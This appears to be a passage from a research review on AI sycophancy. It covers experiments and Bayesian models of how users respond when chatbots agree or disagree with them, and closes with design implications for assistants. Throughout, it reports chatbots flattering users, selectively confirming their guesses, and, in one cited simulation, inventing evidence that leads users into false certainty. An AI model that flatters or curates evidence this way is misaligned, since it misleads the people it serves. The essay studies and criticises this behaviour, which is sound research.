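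A study can also miss convergence if it looks only at averages. In the thirty tasks, people who leaned up moved down and people who leaned down moved up by almost the same amount, so the average choice hardly changed. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) found that people's donations did not differ whether they had talked with an AI adviser, talked with a human adviser or received no advice. If advice also made donations converge, a comparison of average donations would not reveal it.

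Participants had also formed their leanings in the thirty tasks only minutes earlier, and had not defended them to friends or built a reputation on them. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy might do more to confirm people's views on subjects tied to their identity, and they point to the experiments on politics and personal conflicts. In their moral tasks, which come closest to those subjects, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.07, with a standard error of the same size. That result is compatible with both no convergence and the 0.16 found in the other tasks.

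The chatbots also had no information about the participants except what they typed in three minutes. In long-term use, an assistant may store earlier conversations or a profile of the user. In *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Zewe describes research from MIT and Penn State University that found such features often make a model more agreeable over long conversations. If these features raised the share of supporting arguments enough, the convergence could disappear.

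### Whether people want more agreement

After each chat, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they would like to use the same one for a later task. For 1% of participants, one of these choices took effect. Participants liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again (significant only at the 10% level). The differences between models were larger, with GPT-5.2 rated 0.18 points more useful than GPT-4o and requested again 5.6 percentage points more often.

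In the experiments on quarrels, relationships and politics, people preferred the AI that sided with them, but those experiments mostly compared a validating AI with one that challenged or condemned people. Here, the less sycophantic option was an ordinary chatbot that already agreed with participants most of the time. The results are compatible if people dislike opposition but gain little from extra agreement once an assistant is fairly agreeable. Consistent with this, Hall and Hart found that a default chatbot was about as enjoyable as a validating one.

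The purpose of the conversation probably matters too. Participants could earn money by deciding well, and encouragement doesn't help with tasks like calculating a tax bill. They were more likely to want to chat about tasks that were complex or had a correct answer, and less likely to want to chat about moral tasks. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel may want reassurance, which a more sycophantic chatbot provides.

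Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that companies are making their models steadily more sycophantic. They sent the prewritten opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including some released in 2026. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but about three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. Sycophancy has not trended upward since 2024. These were replies to a single message about an economic decision, so they don't show how the models behave after weeks of personal conversation.

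Regular use of AI didn't seem to make people more vulnerable. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 among participants who used AI at least weekly and by 0.10 among the rest, a significant difference. Regular users may be better at getting useful information from a chatbot or quicker to discount its praise, but the experiment didn't randomly assign how often people used AI, so the two groups may differ in other ways. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo are now running an experiment on economically important decisions that tests how people respond to different levels of sycophancy and whether the right level differs between users.

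## Motivated reasoning and rational explanations of the asymmetry

The thirty decision tasks suggest that people may allow for a chatbot's flattery. If they do, its agreement should affect their beliefs little and its disagreement a lot. The betting experiment found the opposite pattern with advice from people. They may have been protecting beliefs they wanted to keep, or they may have had sensible doubts about an adviser who contradicted them. After a single message, these two explanations can predict almost exactly the same change in belief.

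### Wanting to reach a conclusion

Motivated reasoning is reasoning shaped by the wish to reach a particular conclusion and not only by the wish to be accurate. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) argues that people who want to be accurate use the methods they consider most appropriate to the problem, while people who want a particular answer use the methods most likely to produce it.

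Kunda argues that people who want to believe something try to build a case for it that would convince a neutral observer, and accept it only if they succeed. The bias comes from how they search for evidence. For example, students who want to believe they will do well may remember more of their past successes than their failures, without noticing that the search was selective. People therefore believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits", and they often have to accept conclusions they dislike when the arguments are strong.

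If motivated reasoning explains the asymmetry, people should find it easy to explain away a bare "I disagree" from an AI and much harder to dismiss detailed evidence. That fits the debunking experiments, where disagreement without facts did little. But an unbiased person would also respond more to evidence than to a bare contradiction, so the result doesn't favor motivated reasoning.

In a classic experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies that reached opposite conclusions. Both groups found the study on their own side more convincing and said that their views had grown stronger. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge (2006) found similar reactions to arguments about gun control and affirmative action. People spent longer on the arguments they disliked and looked for faults in them. The finding that views grew stronger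 has held up less well than the finding about how people judge evidence. When Guess and Coppock ran their own death penalty experiment, the views of supporters and opponents moved in the same direction.

The motivated account can be written as a change to Bayes' rule. In log-odds, the rule adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to the old belief. A motivated reasoner multiplies it by a weight first:

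new log-odds = old log-odds + w × log(likelihood ratio)

For a Bayesian, the weight w is always 1. For a motivated reasoner, w is smaller when the evidence counts against the conclusion they want. If the user who is 80% sure of an answer asks an AI that is right 70% of the time, and gives welcome evidence a weight of 1 and unwelcome evidence a weight of 0.5, agreement raises their belief to 90%, as it would for a Bayesian, but disagreement lowers it only to 72% instead of 63%. With a weight of zero, disagreement would have no effect, and with a negative weight it would strengthen the belief, producing a backfire.

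### Different starting beliefs can look like motives

According to Kunda, this line of research nearly ended in the 1970s after critics pointed out that people might draw flattering conclusions because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem more plausible. This explanation could fit every experiment presented as evidence of motivated reasoning, and some theorists decided that the dispute could not be resolved.

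For example, someone who has read ten studies finding that the death penalty doesn't deter murder should suspect a mistake in an eleventh that finds it does. They may want the eleventh study to be wrong, but their suspicion doesn't depend on that wish.

Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have raised the same problem for research on politics. Democrats and Republicans want different things to be true, but they also start with different beliefs about the facts and which sources to trust. If they react differently to the same information, either difference could be the cause. Randomly assigning who sees the information doesn't separate the two explanations, because researchers can't randomly assign people to a party.

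Kunda's distinction suggests a test: make people care more about accuracy and see whether the bias shrinks. In experiments by Philip Tetlock, people who expected to justify their judgments to others showed less bias, but only if they knew this before they saw the information. The test isn't decisive, because caring about accuracy also reduces hasty mistakes, and in several other studies the bias persisted despite it.

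### Good news, bad news and dice

Feedback experiments deal with the problem more directly. Participants estimate the probability that, for example, they scored in the top half on a test. They then receive a hint of known reliability and estimate the probability again. The researchers know both the starting belief and the strength of the evidence, so they can calculate what Bayes' rule prescribes and estimate how much weight participants give to good news and to bad news.

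In *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, Eil and Rao (2011) gave people feedback about their intelligence and beauty. After good news, people's beliefs followed Bayes' rule fairly closely. After bad news, people gave too little weight to the strength of the evidence, reacted less predictably, and became reluctant to learn more. On a neutral subject, people responded the same way to positive and negative news.

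According to a review by Coutts, Markus Möbius and colleagues found a similar bias in people's beliefs about their own scores on an intelligence test. Participants reacted too little to all feedback, and especially to bad feedback. Both errors were smaller when some of them judged a robot's performance. This supports the motivated account, since people have no reason to protect a robot's reputation.

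*Good news and bad news are still news* (Coutts, 2018) compared more kinds of event and reached a different conclusion. The 326 participants judged the probability of four events. Two depended on virtual dice, one on historical temperatures, and one on how well the participant had done on a quiz compared with others. Coutts also randomly gave people a chance to win $80, depending on the outcome of some events. After each first estimate, participants received three hints, one at a time, each right two-thirds of the time. Someone who starts at 50% should go to 67% after one positive hint and to 33% after one negative hint.

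Participants gave more weight to negative hints than to positive ones, the reverse of what the motivated account predicts. The pattern was similar for the quiz, for events with a prize and for dice rolls in which they had no stake. Updating was as lopsided for the dice as for participants' own quiz results. Coutts points out that a study comparing only people's own quiz results with somebody else's could have wrongly suggested a reaction to threatened pride, because updating was more lopsided for their own.

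The randomly assigned $80 prizes are especially useful for addressing the objection about starting beliefs, because they give people a reason to want an outcome but no information about whether it happened. Wanting the money had no detectable effect on how people used the hints.

Other results are also mixed. Coutts cites an experiment by Seda Ertac in which people gave more weight to bad news about their performance than to good news, and one by Kai Barron in which people with money at stake did not favor good news. Coutts and Ertac both tested self-image and neither found that people gave good news more weight, which weakens one possible explanation, that people protect their self-image but not their finances. At most, the experiments show that people discount bad news about some traits and under some conditions.

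Disagreement can be good news. For example, a user who is 80% sure that their symptoms are serious gets good news if the AI disagrees. If the asymmetry comes from wishful thinking, the AI's answer should change this user's belief a lot, but if it comes from favoring whatever supports one's current belief, the answer should change it little. Most AI experiments can't distinguish between these two explanations, because they vary whether the AI agrees but not whether its answer is welcome.

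### When the user doesn't know how good the AI is

A user might discount disagreement because it makes the AI seem incompetent. Suppose the user, still 80% sure, thinks the AI is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or worthless (right 50% of the time). A good AI would disagree with this user 26% of the time, either because the user is right and the AI has made one of its rare mistakes (0.8 × 0.1) or because the user is wrong and the AI has noticed (0.2 × 0.9). A worthless AI would disagree 50% of the time. After a disagreement, the probability that the AI is good is therefore:

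0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50) ≈ 34%

In this example, disagreement lowers the probability that the AI is reliable from 50% to 34%, while agreement would have raised it to 60%. People can therefore reasonably trust an AI less after it contradicts them, as they did in many of the experiments. For the same reason, participants who found a study less convincing because it opposed their view of the death penalty were not necessarily biased.

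However, this doesn't produce an asymmetry in belief about the answer itself. Before the AI replies, its average accuracy is 70%, which already accounts for the possibility that it is worthless. Agreement therefore raises the belief to 90% and disagreement lowers it to 63%, exactly as if the user had known that the AI was right 70% of the time.

An asymmetry appears if the user counts the doubt twice, first trusting the AI less because it disagreed and then using this lower trust to judge the same disagreement. With trust at 34%, the AI's average accuracy is about 64%, so the belief would fall only to 70%. If the user made the same mistake after agreement, the belief would rise to 92%. This mistake is easy to make and would look much like motivated reasoning, even though it requires no wish to be right.

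Even without the mistake, trust lost on one question weakens the AI's influence on the next. Suppose the user is 80% sure of the answer to an unrelated second question, and the AI disagrees. Their confidence should fall to 70% if the AI also disagreed the first time, but to 59% if it agreed. An AI that often contradicts confident users will lose influence over them, while one that often agrees will gain it. An experiment that gave some people an AI that always agreed and others one that always disagreed could therefore find an asymmetry from the second question onward, even if everyone reasoned correctly.

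### When the user expects hostility

Disagreement should also count for less if the user expects the AI to disagree whether or not the user is right. Suppose the user thinks the AI agrees with only 50% of people who are right and 20% of people who are wrong. Agreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and raises the user's confidence from 80% to 91%. Disagreement has a ratio of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and lowers it only to 71%.

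This asymmetry is rational. Praise from a harsh critic is more informative than criticism from one, so agreement moves the belief about twice as far in log-odds as disagreement does. The two final beliefs are almost identical to the motivated reasoner's 90% and 72%, so a researcher who saw only those beliefs could not tell whether they came from a rational or a motivated reasoner.

The user doesn't need to be sure that the AI is hostile. Suppose they think it is equally likely to be hostile or to be a fair adviser that is right 70% of the time. Disagreement then raises the probability that it is hostile from 50% to 60% and lowers the user's belief in the answer to 68%, while agreement raises that belief to 91%. Disagreement makes the AI look biased and also has less effect than it would coming from a fair adviser, even though the user counts it only once.

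This explanation may apply to politics, where people saw challenging chatbots as biased. It also fits DiGiuseppe and Robison's finding that warnings of partisan bias made ChatGPT less persuasive. It is less likely to explain the self-diagnosis experiment, whose participants had no obvious reason to think that a symptom checker was biased toward contradicting them.

### When the user expects flattery

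Most chatbots err in the other direction. Suppose the user knows that the AI agrees with 95% of people who are right and 70% of people who are wrong. The AI would behave this way if it repeated the user's answer 65% of the time and otherwise gave an honest judgment that was right 86% of the time. The likelihood ratio is only 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4, for agreement and 0.05/0.30, or one-sixth, for disagreement. The table compares the three cases.

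| What the user thinks of the AI | Agrees if user is right | Agrees if user is wrong | Belief after agreement | Belief after disagreement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good or worthless, equally likely | 70% | 30% | 90% | 63% | +0.85 or −0.85 |
| Hostile | 50% | 20% | 91% | 71% | +0.92 or −0.47 |
| Sycophantic | 95% | 70% | 84% | 40% | +0.31 or −1.79 |

A user who knows that the AI is this sycophantic should change their answer after a single disagreement. People who gain more confidence from a chatbot's agreement than they lose from its disagreement either don't expect flattery or don't allow for it. In the political experiments, participants saw the validating chatbots as unbiased, which suggests that many people don't expect flattery.

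Conlon and Schwardmann develop a similar idea in a model of the thirty decision tasks. Two users have different estimates of the best choice, and the AI has a noisy estimate of its own. It shifts its message toward each user's leaning, by an amount that represents its sycophancy. Each user subtracts the shift they expect, then takes a weighted average of the result and their original estimate. The distance between their choices changes by:

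w × [2 × (actual shift − expected shift) − original distance]

Here w is the weight that users give to the AI. It is smaller when they are unsure how sycophantic the AI is.

Suppose the two users would choose 60 and 40 without advice, the AI's estimate is 50, and w is 0.5. The AI shifts its message by 5 towards each user's view, telling the first user 55 and the second 45. If both users expect this shift, they infer that the AI's estimate is 50 and choose 55 and 45, so the distance between them falls from 20 to 10. If the AI shifts its messages by 10 but the users still expect 5, they choose 57.5 and 42.5. A shift of 15 leaves them at 60 and 40, and a larger one moves them further apart.

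In this model, mild support can count as disagreement. If the AI tells the first user 53, that is still closer to the user's view than its own estimate is. But the user expected more support, so they infer that the AI's real estimate is 48 and lower their choice from 60 to 54. Similarly, someone used to hearing that their plans are brilliant might start to worry when a chatbot calls one "reasonable".

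The model explains how mostly supportive advice could make people's views converge, and why the more sycophantic chatbot produced less convergence. It also predicts that people who underestimate sycophancy will converge less. Conlon and Schwardmann see support for this prediction in the ordinary chatbot's smaller effect on people who rarely used AI.

The experiment's other results fit the model less well. Under the model, inexperienced users should have converged less with the more sycophantic chatbot, but it narrowed the gap by 0.03 standard deviations both for people who used AI at least weekly and for everyone else. Participants might also have learned to expect its extra flattery as the experiment went on. The gap narrowed slightly more in the last five tasks than in the first five (by 0.07 compared with essentially zero), but the difference could easily be due to chance. The chatbots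 weren't labeled, so participants may not have been able to tell them apart. The model is therefore a possible explanation for the convergence, but the experiment doesn't show that people make this adjustment.

### How selected evidence misleads a rational user

People can become entrenched even if they weigh agreement and disagreement equally, provided that the AI mostly agrees with them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, by Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths, models how this happens. A user tells a chatbot what they believe, and the chatbot responds with examples that would be common if that belief were true. The user mistakes these examples for a fair sample of the world.

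Suppose a user gives theory A a probability of 60% and theory B 40%. Examples of one kind make up 80% of all examples if A is true and 20% if B is true. Seeing an example of this kind raises the user's belief in A to 86%, and seeing the other kind lowers it to 27%. If a chatbot chooses examples at random from the real world, users get closer to the truth on average. After one example, their average belief in A will be 74% if A is true and 39% if B is true.

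A sycophantic chatbot instead chooses its example as if the user's stated theory were true. If 60% of such users say A and 40% say B, their average belief in A after one example is exactly 60%, whichever theory is true, so as a group they have learned nothing. But a user who keeps saying A will mostly see examples that support A. Three in a row are enough to make them 99% sure, and that confidence depends on which theory they happened to mention first.

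Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with 557 people and a well-known puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. Many people guess a narrower rule, such as "numbers that increase by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and rated how likely it was to be correct. Between rounds, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence that fitted the true rule.

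| How the chatbot behaved | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose sequences that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Had no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Chose sequences that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Gave random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

Of the participants who used a fifth version, which praised their thinking but had no instructions about which sequences to choose, 11.8% found the rule. The ordinary chatbot was no better than the one designed to confirm people's guesses. It could mislead people without flattering them or giving them false information, because a sequence such as 8, 10, 12 does follow the rule.

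Sequences that contradicted participants' guesses lowered their confidence about twice as much as confirming sequences raised it, so participants didn't ignore contrary evidence. The larger drop is reasonable because one counterexample can rule out a guess, while no single confirming example can prove it. However, the comparison is flawed because each rating referred to the participant's current guess, which may have changed between rounds. The 56.8-point fall may also be partly due to people who couldn't think of any rule that fit random even numbers. More people in that group quit early, and 16% gave no final rating.

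In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Kartik Chandra and colleagues simulate much longer conversations. The user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion and the chatbot reports one piece of evidence. Each piece favors one side by a ratio of 3 to 2, so one report raises an undecided user's confidence in that side only from 50% to 60%. A user who takes the reports at face value becomes 99% sure of the false claim once the reports supporting it outnumber those opposing it by 12.

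Simulated users very rarely become 99% sure of a false claim when the chatbot is impartial. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, even if it has to invent the evidence. If it does this only 10% of the time, users still become 99% sure of the false claim significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. If it always does this, half of them become that sure, because nothing they hear depends on the truth. A chatbot that invents evidence at random does less damage because it doesn't build on what the user said before.

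Chandra and colleagues also simulated two remedies. The first limited the chatbot to true facts but let it choose which ones to report. This reduced false certainty without eliminating it, because selected facts can also mislead. The second made users aware that the chatbot might be sycophantic, so they tried to estimate how often from its replies. This helped more, but some of these users still became certain of the false claim. Their risk was highest at moderate levels of sycophancy, because constant flattery was easy to notice. With both remedies, the risk was still lower than for an unsuspecting user, but selected facts misled informed users more often than invented ones did. Chandra and colleagues suspect that this is because selection is harder to detect.

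If informed users' assumptions about the chatbot are correct and they start out 50% sure of the false claim, probability theory limits their chance of ever becoming 99% sure of it to about 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they considered possible. An unsuspecting user's chance can be as high as 1 in 2. A risk of up to about 1% could still harm many people if hundreds of millions use chatbots, but in this model sycophancy does far more harm when users mistakenly trust the chatbot than when they allow for its sycophancy.

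Real users may notice a chatbot's flattery and not act on it. Chandra and colleagues mention two men whose conversations with chatbots led them into delusions. Both came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering them but kept talking to it. In other studies, some people noticed a chatbot's sycophancy and didn't mind it. Neither reaction fits a model in which people discount flattery as soon as they recognize it.

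### Learning too slowly from AI

Other 2026 experiments suggest that people underreact to AI in general. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied how 240 people learned about an AI's accuracy. Participants used it for grammar, travel planning and questions about images, where it was right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time. After each of ten trials per task, they saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

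The researchers calculated what each person should have concluded by treating their initial opinion as if it came from earlier trials. For example, someone might think the AI is right 70% of the time, as firmly as if they had seen it succeed in seven trials out of ten. They should then lower their estimate to 7/11, or 64%, after one failure and raise it to 8/11, or 73%, after one success. The researchers measured how firmly people held their opinions by asking them beforehand what they would think after one success or one failure. Participants' estimates changed in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have (a slope of 0.52, where 1 would match Bayes' rule).

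In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju reanalyzed these data and found that 67.3% of the estimates hadn't changed. Among those that had, the slope was 0.95. The average may therefore combine many unchanged reports with a smaller number of nearly full-sized changes. But choosing only the reports that changed tends to select large reactions, and people who reported the same number may have shifted their beliefs slightly without bothering to report it.

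These estimates concern the AI's reliability. The photograph experiment by Kovach and colleagues instead measured the user's own answer to a question and found a similar degree of underreaction. When they fitted a weighted version of Bayes' rule, the AI's recommendation had a weight of 0.51.

Like general distrust, underreacting equally to agreement and disagreement doesn't create an asymmetry. If people give both half their proper weight, agreement raises an 80% belief to 86% and disagreement lowers it to 72%. A motivated reasoner's belief also falls to 72% after disagreement, but it rises to 90% after agreement. To show that people are motivated, a study therefore has to show that they react more strongly to agreement, as well as that they react weakly to disagreement.

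In the photograph experiment, agreement had a weaker effect than disagreement. Once participants were about 62% sure that someone was over 21, the AI's agreement had no detectable effect on their average belief. A ceiling can't explain this, since a participant at 70% would rise to about 87% under the benchmark formula.

Kovach and colleagues found that a different rule described people's average behavior better than the weighted Bayesian one. The AI told participants only whether a person was "more likely" to be over or under 21. Under this rule, someone who is 80% sure that the person is over 21 doesn't change their belief when the AI says "more likely over 21", because they already agree. If the AI says "more likely under 21", they move part of the way toward 50%, the nearest belief that fits the message, and end up at about 63% with the estimated weights. People who follow this rule treat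 the AI's message as a claim to accept or reject rather than as evidence of a certain strength.

This may help explain why agreement had a much larger effect in the self-diagnosis experiment. The AI gave reasons for its diagnosis, and a person who already accepts a conclusion can still learn a new reason for it. An experiment could test this by varying whether the same AI gives a reason when it agrees.

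### Observations that would separate the explanations

Future experiments would benefit most from asking participants, before the AI replies, how often it would agree with them if they were right and how often if they were wrong. The answers give the likelihood ratios each participant assigns to agreement and disagreement. If someone who suspects the AI is hostile changes their belief by the amount those ratios imply, they are being consistent, even if the suspicion is mistaken. If they change their belief less than their answers imply after disagreement, but not after agreement, they are treating the two unequally. The questions have to come first because people who have just rejected an AI's advice may call the AI biased to justify rejecting it.

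Researchers could adapt Coutts's prizes to identify the effect of wishes. Participants would choose between two diagnoses, then learn which one, picked at random, would earn them a bonus if correct. An AI with known error rates would then recommend one of the diagnoses. For participants whose bonus depends on the diagnosis they rejected, the AI's disagreement would be good news.

| Explanation | Which messages count for more than they should? | Effect of learning the AI's true error rates |
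|---|---|---|
| Motivated reasoning about the outcome | Those that favor the diagnosis with the bonus | Bias remains |
| Confirmation bias | Those that favor the participant's first choice | Bias remains |
| Double-counted doubt | Those that favor the participant's first choice | Bias disappears |
| Suspected hostility | None, given what the participant expects | Asymmetry disappears |

Confirmation bias and the wish to have been right all along both favor the first choice, so the bonus would not separate them. Researchers could separate them by showing some participants a first choice made by a stranger. Participants in the experiment by Park and colleagues even favored evidence that agreed with an outside cue, which suggests that a wish to have been right is at most part of the cause.

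Telling people the AI's error rates works only if they believe and remember them. In the photograph experiment, half the participants read that the AI was right about 76% of the time, but at the end their average estimate was 68%, almost the same as that of participants who never saw the figure. Researchers would need to check these estimates during the task, or first let participants watch the AI get practice questions right and wrong.

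## What the evidence implies for designing assistants

Suppose 100 users each answer a two-option question. All are 70% confident, but only 60 are right, so the group is overconfident by 10 points. They then consult an assistant that is right 80% of the time, regardless of the user's answer. It agrees with 48 of the users who are right and 8 of those who are wrong. If agreement adds 10 points of confidence and disagreement changes nothing, average confidence rises to 75.6% while accuracy stays at 60%, so overconfidence grows to 15.6 points. An assistant that agreed with everyone would raise it to 20 points.

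The honest assistant's agreement justifies the 10 points it adds to users' confidence. Of the 56 users it agrees with, 86% are right, and they are only 80% confident. The problem is with the 44 users it contradicts, who stay 70% confident although only 27% of them are right.

The result changes if some of these 44 users switch to the assistant's answer. The table assumes that users with right answers and users with wrong answers switch at the same rate, and that those who switch are 70% confident in their new answer.

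| Contradicted users who switch | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 75.6% | 15.6 points |
| A quarter | 65% | 75.6% | 10.6 points |
| Half | 70% | 75.6% | 5.6 points |
| All | 80% | 75.6% | −4.4 points |

In the self-diagnosis experiment, people gave up 45.7% of the diagnoses that the AI contradicted. At that rate, accuracy in this example would rise to about 69% and overconfidence would fall to 6.5 points, lower than before the conversation. An assistant that worsens calibration (how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right) can therefore produce the same average confidence as one that improves it.

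Sycophancy also does more harm when people listen to disagreement. Suppose the assistant endorses half the answers it would otherwise have contradicted. If users never change their answers when contradicted, this raises overconfidence only from 15.6 to 17.8 points. If half the contradicted users change their answers, it raises overconfidence from 5.6 to 12.8 points and lowers accuracy from 70% to 65%. The experiments in which AI disagreement changed minds therefore strengthen the case against sycophancy.

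### Withholding agreement and stating uncertainty

Several design choices could make an assistant's agreement more informative or its disagreement more useful. The table grades how well experiments support each one.

| Design choice | Support | Most useful missing test |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold unwarranted agreement | Strong for heavy flattery, moderate for the milder kind | Remove only the unwarranted agreement from an ordinary assistant |
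| Give evidence against the user's own reasons | Strong for evidence, moderate for tailoring | Use a rebuttal written for another user with the same belief |
| Include opposing considerations in supportive replies | Moderate | Vary how much of the reply they take up |
| State uncertainty when agreeing | Moderate to weak | Compare hedged and plain agreement on questions with known answers |
| Ask for the user's reasoning first | Weak | Compare asking before and after the assistant forms its answer |
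| Warn users about sycophancy | Evidence against it as protection for beliefs | Attach the same warning to agreeing and disagreeing replies |

The case for withholding unwarranted agreement rests on randomized comparisons in quarrels, politics and everyday decisions, where more one-sided support left people more sure of their own side. Such support can also affect what people do. Lee reports that in an exploratory measure from the quarrel experiments, the share of people who apologized or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50% with the sycophantic AI. But when participants discussed their own quarrels, the other chatbot condemned whatever they had done, so an assistant that only stopped flattering people would probably have a smaller effect.

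An assistant helps most if it gives the answer it would have given without knowing what the user thought. Withholding agreement doesn't require looking for something to criticize. In the opening example, contradicting more users at random would make both agreement and disagreement less informative.

When the assistant agrees, it could state how sure it is, because the user can't tell from a plain "you're right" how much more confident to become. Suppose a user is 70% sure of an answer to a two-option question, and the assistant judges the question independently. The user's confidence should rise to 78% if the assistant is 60% sure of the same answer, and to 95% if the assistant is 90% sure.

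People do use an AI's stated confidence, though not always correctly. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a brief animation of colored dots, then an AI's judgment of which color was more common and how confident it was. Participants said whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether they had been correct. The colors were equally common, so only the AI's confidence could help them decide. Participants with an overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials and 19% in the last ten.

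Li and Steyvers describe how people interpret the AI's confidence with a straight line in log-odds:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence

A person who takes the AI's figures at face value has b = 0 and w = 1. Participants started with an average b of 0.60 and an average w of 0.69, although they varied widely. Someone with those averages would read a stated 50% as about 65% and a stated 60% as about 71%. Tentative agreement may therefore reassure new users more than it should.

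The participants learned to correct for overconfidence because they got feedback after every trial, but someone who asks an assistant about a job offer may never find out whether its answer was right. When Li and Steyvers made high confidence a sign that the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants still hadn't adapted well by the end. Developers should therefore make assistants' stated confidence accurate rather than expect users to adjust for it.

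Users may also stop expressing doubt themselves. In experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people hardly ever said "I don't know" when they could consult an AI whose advice was usually wrong. Paying them for accuracy made them follow the AI less often and answer more accurately, but it made them only slightly more willing to withhold an answer. They still withheld answers much less often than people without AI. If incentives don't restore that caution, an assistant needs to say when it is unsure.

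The evidence for having assistants state uncertainty is still only moderate to weak. Li and Steyvers studied judgments about an AI, not how a person's own belief changes when the AI agrees with it. Wu and colleagues found that hedged messages changed beliefs less than plainly worded ones, which suggests that hedging agreement would make people less overconfident. But hedging also weakens justified corrections, so an assistant should not hedge everything to the same degree.

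### Objections with enough space to matter

When an assistant disagrees, it should address the reasons the user has given. In the debunking experiments, disagreement backed by evidence lowered belief far more than disagreement without it, while the benefit of tailoring the evidence to the person was less certain. If someone thinks a medicine is unsafe because a friend fell ill after taking it, the assistant could explain how often people fall ill in a given week without taking it. If the assistant only says that the medicine is safe, the user can dismiss the claim by deciding that the assistant is biased.

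A supportive reply also needs to give objections enough space. In Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026), the researcher Oleg Urminsky describes experiments on what he calls the narrow search effect. People who suspect that caffeine is harmful tend to search for its risks, so they mostly find pages about them. When asked about caffeine's benefits, ChatGPT typically described them over several paragraphs, then added at the end that too much caffeine can be harmful. Urminsky says this closing caveat was not enough to offset the rest of the answer.

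Changing the question worked better. Microsoft's search engine Bing sometimes turned a slanted query such as "Why is nuclear energy dangerous?" into one about risks and benefits, and on those topics the narrow search effect disappeared. Bing chose which queries to rewrite, so those topics may have differed from the others in other ways. Urminsky and his colleagues also tried making people aware of the problem. That didn't seem to work very well, although he notes that their tests of it were limited.

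Participants had mostly searched to understand caffeine's effects rather than to confirm their views, so a broader answer was closer to what they wanted. Urminsky expects that people would report different goals on heated political issues.

Two earlier results suggest the same conclusion. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* found a benefit from randomly chosen examples, and opposing arguments were linked to convergence in the thirty decision tasks.

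But a two-sided reply can mislead when the evidence is one-sided. A user who correctly believes that vaccines don't cause autism might become less sure of it if the reply gave equal space to the opposite view. The assistant should judge how strong the opposing considerations are and give them space in proportion. A fixed rule, such as one objection for every supporting point, would avoid that judgment but distort many answers.

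### Asking questions and giving warnings

An assistant could ask for the user's reasoning before answering. This would show which evidence the user relies on, and might lead them to notice a gap in it themselves. *KnowSim* (2026) includes instructions for such a Socratic assistant. The assistant should ask, for instance, why a factor would change the outcome, and should not quiz the user on facts they could look up.

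There is little evidence that questions help. *Engaging with AI* (2025) tested an interface that gave people AI-generated questions to make them examine the AI's suggestions. Trust in the AI fell significantly (p = 0.032), but people's ratings of its accuracy did not change significantly (p = 0.543). Lower trust could be an improvement if people had trusted the AI too much, but neither measure shows whether they made better decisions. In the thirty decision tasks, the number of questions the chatbot asked was unrelated to convergence.

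Questions could even backfire, since Tomaino's account implies that people who put their reasons into words may become more attached to their view. Stating a view also gives a sycophantic assistant something to agree with. The assistant might avoid these problems by first working out an answer to a neutral version of the question, as Bing did with some searches, and only then using the person's reasons to decide what to explain. This design is plausible but still needs a direct test.

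Adding a warning is easier than redesigning the assistant, but it doesn't seem to protect users' judgment. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,610 people on AI advice about interpersonal conflicts. Participants saw either no label, a label saying that the adviser was an AI, a warning that it was sycophantic, or a stronger warning that also described how sycophancy affects relationships and well-being. The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any measure. Warnings about sycophancy changed how people saw the AI and made them less dependent on it, but its replies influenced their judgment as much as they did without a warning.

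This counts against the idea that informed users will discount flattery, as Chandra and colleagues' simulated users largely did. Real users seem able to accept the warning without applying it to the reply they are reading, perhaps because a supportive reply about their own situation sounds true even when they know the adviser tends to be supportive.

By contrast, when ChatGPT contradicted people, DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings about partisan bias reduced its persuasive effect by about a quarter. If warnings generally weaken disagreement more than agreement, labeling an assistant as unreliable could leave its users more entrenched. The two experiments used different topics and warnings, so this is a conjecture. Reducing dependence is still useful because people who rely less on a flattering assistant may ask somebody else.

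### The costs of honest disagreement

Users may leave an assistant that contradicts them. Suppose a random 50 of the 100 users in the opening example leave for an assistant that always agrees, and half the contradicted users who stay switch answers. Accuracy across all 100 rises from 60% to 65%, but average overconfidence also rises, from 10 points to 12.8. The honest assistant improves overall calibration only if fewer than about 31% leave. The people who leave may also be those who most need correcting, which would make the loss larger.

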